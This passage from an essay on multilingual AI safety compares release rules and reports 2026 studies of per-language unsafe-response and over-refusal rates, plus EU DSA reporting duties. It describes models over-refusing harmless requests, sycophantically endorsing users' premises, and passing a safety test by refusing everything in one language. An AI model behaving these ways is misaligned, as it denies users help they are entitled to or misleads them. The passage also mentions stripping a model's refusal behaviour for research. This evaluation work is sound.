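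A model can also harm users by agreeing with them. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, gave six fairly small models prompts in 38 languages, each with one fixed reply that endorsed the user's premise and another that declined or disagreed. They then measured which reply each model rated more probable. In five languages that are almost absent from models' training data, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, the models favoured agreement 11 to 36 percentage points more often than in well-resourced languages. The gap was no smaller on dangerous subjects. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and 18.2 on neutral ones. These figures may not match what the models would write themselves, since a model trained on very little Lao could favour whichever reply has the more familiar words.

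### Four rules and three models

Suppose a product receives 10,000 requests about self-harm that could draw a harmful answer. As in the earlier traffic example, 1% are in language 10 and 11% are in each of the other nine languages.

| Model | Harmful answers in language 10 (100 requests) | Harmful answers elsewhere (9,900 requests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 99 | 120 |
| B | 3.5 | 346.5 | 350 |
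| C | 7 | 231 | 238 |

A traffic-weighted mean selects model A, which gives the fewest harmful answers. This is the utilitarian choice if all harmful answers are about equally bad. Speakers of language 10 can object that they face a 21% risk so that other people's risk can be 1% instead of 3.5%. The rule also gives less protection to languages with less traffic. If only 10 of the 10,000 requests were in language 10, A would still give the fewest harmful answers overall even if it answered all 10 harmfully.

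Only B passes a floor that allows at most 5% unsafe responses in any language. This floor reflects the sufficientarian view that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of protection. A utilitarian would object that choosing B over A prevents 17.5 harmful answers in language 10 but adds 247.5 elsewhere, about 14 for each one prevented. A defender of the floor could compare individuals instead of totals. B lowers the risk for a speaker of language 10 by 17.5 percentage points and raises it for anyone else by only 2.5.

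An Atkinson-style score based on squared unsafe-response rates selects B if languages are weighted equally, but A if they are weighted by traffic. It suits prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse-off without setting a cut-off. Someone who believes in a guaranteed minimum would object that small gains for enough people can still outweigh a very bad result in a small language. A guaranteed minimum is also easier for the public to check, because a speaker of language 10 can compare that language's unsafe-response rate with one published limit.

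The fourth rule applies a floor, then picks the lowest traffic-weighted mean. It again selects B if the ceiling is 5% and C if it is 7%. The rule is purely utilitarian above the floor, so a prioritarian may dislike the choice of C, which fails twice as often as B in three languages. The utilitarian's objection still applies below the floor.

That objection is much weaker if the developer applies the floor to each language separately. Using B in language 10 and A in the other nine, as described earlier, would produce about 103 harmful answers, fewer than any of the three models alone, and every language would pass. If no second model is available, the developer can still release A in the nine languages where it passes, but must then decide what to offer speakers of language 10.

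### Passing a safety test by refusing

Model A could also meet the 5% ceiling by refusing every request in language 10, which would make it useless to anyone who speaks only that language. Its unsafe-response rate would then be zero in language 10 and 1% in the others, and it would rank first by the mean, the worst-language rate and the Atkinson-style score.

Poor comprehension can have a similar effect. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that can use outside software and examined the replies they gave to harmful requests without using it. Only 2.0% of these replies were harmful, but the smaller models refused in just 65.5% of their replies in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. The paper attributes these models' low rate of harm partly to their inability to understand or answer in the user's language.

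In languages that models read badly, too few refusals can be a bigger problem than too many. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, models refused an average of only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, but often answered harmful ones.

Outside English, one model may answer more unsafe prompts while another refuses more safe ones. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) gave two small models the same prompts in English and 11 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts about as often in most languages as in English, but its rate of refusing safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. A developer who measured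 only unsafe responses would have missed most of Qwen's problem.

### What safety training costs in each language

Counting refusals also misses answers that are merely less helpful. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tried to measure the whole loss of usefulness from safety training by comparing four models with altered copies that had lost most of their tendency to refuse. Developers make such copies by finding a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and adjusting the model's weights to remove it, without further training.

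Each model and its altered copy answered 300 harmless but sensitive-looking prompts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which answer was more helpful, seeing each pair of answers twice with the order reversed. The "safety cost" is the altered copy's win rate, so 50% means neither version was more helpful overall.

| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Difference | Difference for answers of similar length |
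|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages are consistently worse off than English speakers. Their results support this for two of the four models, but the difference is close to zero for Llama and reversed for Qwen3. They suggest that Qwen3's safety training takes effect less often outside English. This explanation is not very convincing, because Qwen3's unsafe-response rate was 6.7% in English and averaged 7.0% in the other languages.

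The name "safety cost" is also a little misleading. Gemma's 36.8% means that the judge still preferred the safety-trained version more often than not, but by a smaller margin than in English. It does not mean that users lost 36.8% of the model's usefulness. Altering a model can also damage it, and Gemma's average on a set of general tasks fell from 66.0 to 62.2. The comparison between languages is therefore more informative than the level in any one of them, provided that the damage is similar in each.

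Yoon and colleagues checked this with 300 ordinary instructions that should not trigger any caution. The difference between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Most of the difference in these two models therefore seems to come from how they handle sensitive subjects. Using GPT-5.2 as a second judge produced similar differences between languages. Native speakers checked a sample of the judgments in English, Korean and Chinese, but not in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai.

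On the hardest prompts, refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness. On the two easier sets, the models rarely refused, and the loss came mainly from answers that gave fewer practical steps or covered less. An over-refusal test would not detect these weaker answers. For someone asking how to leave a violent partner, a polite but vague answer may be little better than a refusal.

The researchers also trained two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, that differed only in a quarter of their training examples. In one version, that quarter was English safety data. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. This agrees with the result for the larger Qwen3 model, which supports the method, but it is not evidence that the safety cost is generally higher for speakers of other languages.

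### Why both errors need a floor

A safety floor alone can miss excessive refusals of harmless prompts. In Thai, Gemma's unsafe-response rate was 3.5%, the lowest of its six languages, but it refused 41% of the hardest harmless prompts, compared with 22% in English. In Vietnamese, its unsafe-response rate was 8.3% and it refused 53% of these prompts, both higher than in English.

The next table, calculated from the rates that Yoon and colleagues report, summarises three of the models in the six languages. The harmless prompts are the hardest of their three sets.

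| Model | Unsafe responses, mean | Unsafe responses, worst language | Harmless prompts refused, mean | Harmless prompts refused, worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.3% | 16.2% | 11.8% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.4% | 9.2% | 21.5% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.5% | 8.3% | 38.7% | 53% |

When each model is judged by its worst language, Gemma is the safest of the three, but it leads Qwen2.5 by only three answers out of 315. Gemma also refuses harmless prompts far more often than the others. If a release rule allowed at most 10% of responses to be unsafe and 30% of harmless prompts to be refused, only Qwen2.5 would pass in all six languages. Llama would exceed the limit for unsafe responses in four languages, and Gemma would exceed the limit for refusals in five.

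The average of the two error rates can stay the same while one rises and the other falls. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B to be safer in many languages, first on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, then on pairs of better and worse responses.

| Olmo-3-7B | Unsafe-response rate | Over-refusal rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 21.5% | 2.7% | 12.1% |
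| After the first stage | 4.3% | 28.4% | 16.4% |
| After the second stage | 2.9% | 19.8% | 11.4% |

The final model's average is almost the same as the original's, but its main fault is now refusing harmless requests rather than answering harmful ones. Some of the extra refusals may be correct, because many of the "harmless" labels are doubtful. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since the same training reduced both errors in Apertus-8B, cutting unsafe responses from 10.3% to 1.4% and over-refusal from 10.3% to 6.3%.

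Averaging can also hide a difference between models in one language. In Al Sahili and colleagues' Turkish tests, Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 30.5% of unsafe prompts and refused 10.7% of safe ones. Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 24.9% of unsafe prompts and refused 20.6% of safe ones. The two error rates average 20.6% for Llama and 22.8% for Qwen, which are close even though Qwen refused nearly twice as many safe prompts. Llama's higher rate of answering unsafe prompts could matter more to someone who writes about self-harm, while Qwen's extra refusals could matter more to someone who asks an innocent question about medicines.

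Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, also call for tracking both errors in every language. They argue that speakers of low-resource languages get more harmful answers and less useful ones. Their main figures come from tests of GPT-4 published in 2024, in which harmful answers rose from 1% in English to about 35% in low-resource languages and success at following instructions fell by about 20 points. The second figure measures general usefulness, so it cannot show how often the model wrongly refused.

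If $r_i$ is the unsafe-response rate in language $i$ and $q_i$ is the over-refusal rate, a rule with two floors allows release in that language only when

$$r_i \le z \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \le y.$$

The developer then uses traffic-weighted means to choose among the models that pass. The ceilings $z$ and $y$ make sense only for a named set of prompts, because results depend on the prompts. In Thai, for example, Gemma refused 7% of the prompts in one over-refusal test and 41% in the harder version. A separate ceiling for self-harm is also sensible, since a good result on copyright or privacy should not make up for a bad one on self-harm.

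### When one language fails

Testing two ceilings in each of ten languages makes 20 tests, so even an acceptable model may fail one by chance. A developer should therefore repeat a failed test with new prompts before acting on it. Suppose model A fails again in language 10.

Delaying the release everywhere would protect speakers of language 10 no better than withholding the product from them alone. It would also deprive everyone else of a model that passed, which makes it a form of levelling down. The best argument for a general delay is that it gives the developer a strong incentive to fix the problem. A short delay may be reasonable if the repair is nearly ready.

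Releasing A only in the nine languages that passed avoids this loss but may leave speakers of language 10 with nothing. Blocking a language amounts to an over-refusal rate of 100%, so a developer should not count it as a pass. The developer may also have little commercial reason to return to a language that brings in 1% of the traffic. Publishing a date for the next test would make the language harder to forget.

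What users would lose if the product were withheld depends on what they would use it for. If one message in 200 in language 10 concerned self-harm, A would give about one harmful answer to such a request for every 1,000 messages. Blocking the language would prevent that answer but also remove the other 999, which might include help with homework, official letters or a sick child. The harm from one dangerous answer to a suicidal person could still outweigh the benefit of all the others, but we can't tell from a failure rate alone whether it does.

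Whether to withhold a model also depends on where people go instead. Suppose model A is withheld and half of its 100 self-harm requests go to another chatbot, which answers 40% of those harmfully. Users then receive 20 harmful answers, compared with 21 from model A, and the people who don't switch get no help. Withholding a product is much easier to defend when a safer alternative exists in the same language, such as a telephone helpline or an older model that passed. Lucas and colleagues want affected communities to help define what counts as harm. Those communities should also have a say in whether a flawed product is better than none.

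A narrower option is to block only the subject that failed. The product could answer ordinary questions in language 10 but respond to any mention of self-harm with a message written by a native speaker that includes a local helpline. This requires a filter that recognises the subject in that language. To bring A's rate from 21% down to 5%, the filter would have to stop 76% of the harmful answers. One of the moderation systems described earlier missed 77% of hateful messages in Hindi written in Latin letters. A filter that missed the same share of harmful answers would lower A's rate only to about 16%. The filter may also block harmless messages, so the developer would have to repeat both tests with it switched on.

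Human review is more practical for smaller languages because there are fewer conversations to read. But reviewers need to know both the language and the subject, and someone in crisis may not be able to wait. If software can't pick out the dangerous conversations, reviewers would have to read all of them, which would seriously intrude on users' privacy.

A warning is the easiest option to implement, but it protects users the least. It might be enough when a model's over-refusal rate in a language is slightly above the limit, since bilingual users can ask again in another language. It is not enough when the model fails badly on self-harm in that language, because a warning is unlikely to help a child or someone who is suicidal recognise a dangerous answer.

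It is hard to find clear public cases of a developer withholding a language because a model failed a safety test in it. More commonly, developers list the languages that a model officially supports. Of the languages other than English in the study by Yoon and colleagues, Llama-3.3 officially supported only Thai. The model's unsafe-response rate was 8.9% in Thai and 7.9% in English, but between 12.7% and 16.2% in the four unsupported languages. The list therefore indicated where the model was less safe, but it did not stop the model from answering in Vietnamese or Arabic. Anyone can download Llama, so its developer cannot block a language in other companies' products.

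### A European rule on results by language

European law already requires some companies to publish results by language, though not specifically on chatbot safety. Under Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), very large online platforms must report how many people they assign to content moderation in each applicable official language of the member states. They must also describe the moderators' language skills and give indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each language. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, and the largest services must report twice a year.

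This duty may not apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classifies ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. In the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the passage on languages names only platforms, but the next paragraph, on numbers of users, names both platforms and search engines. The difference may be deliberate.

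ChatGPT's search function has other duties. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data and transparency reports. OpenAI had until the end of November 2026 to comply, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). An auditor could ask for unsafe-response and over-refusal rates by language as part of a risk assessment, but the passage on languages sets no minimum standard for either. Even for platforms, that passage covers only official languages of the member states, which leaves out Arabic and Ukrainian, which millions of people in the EU speak.
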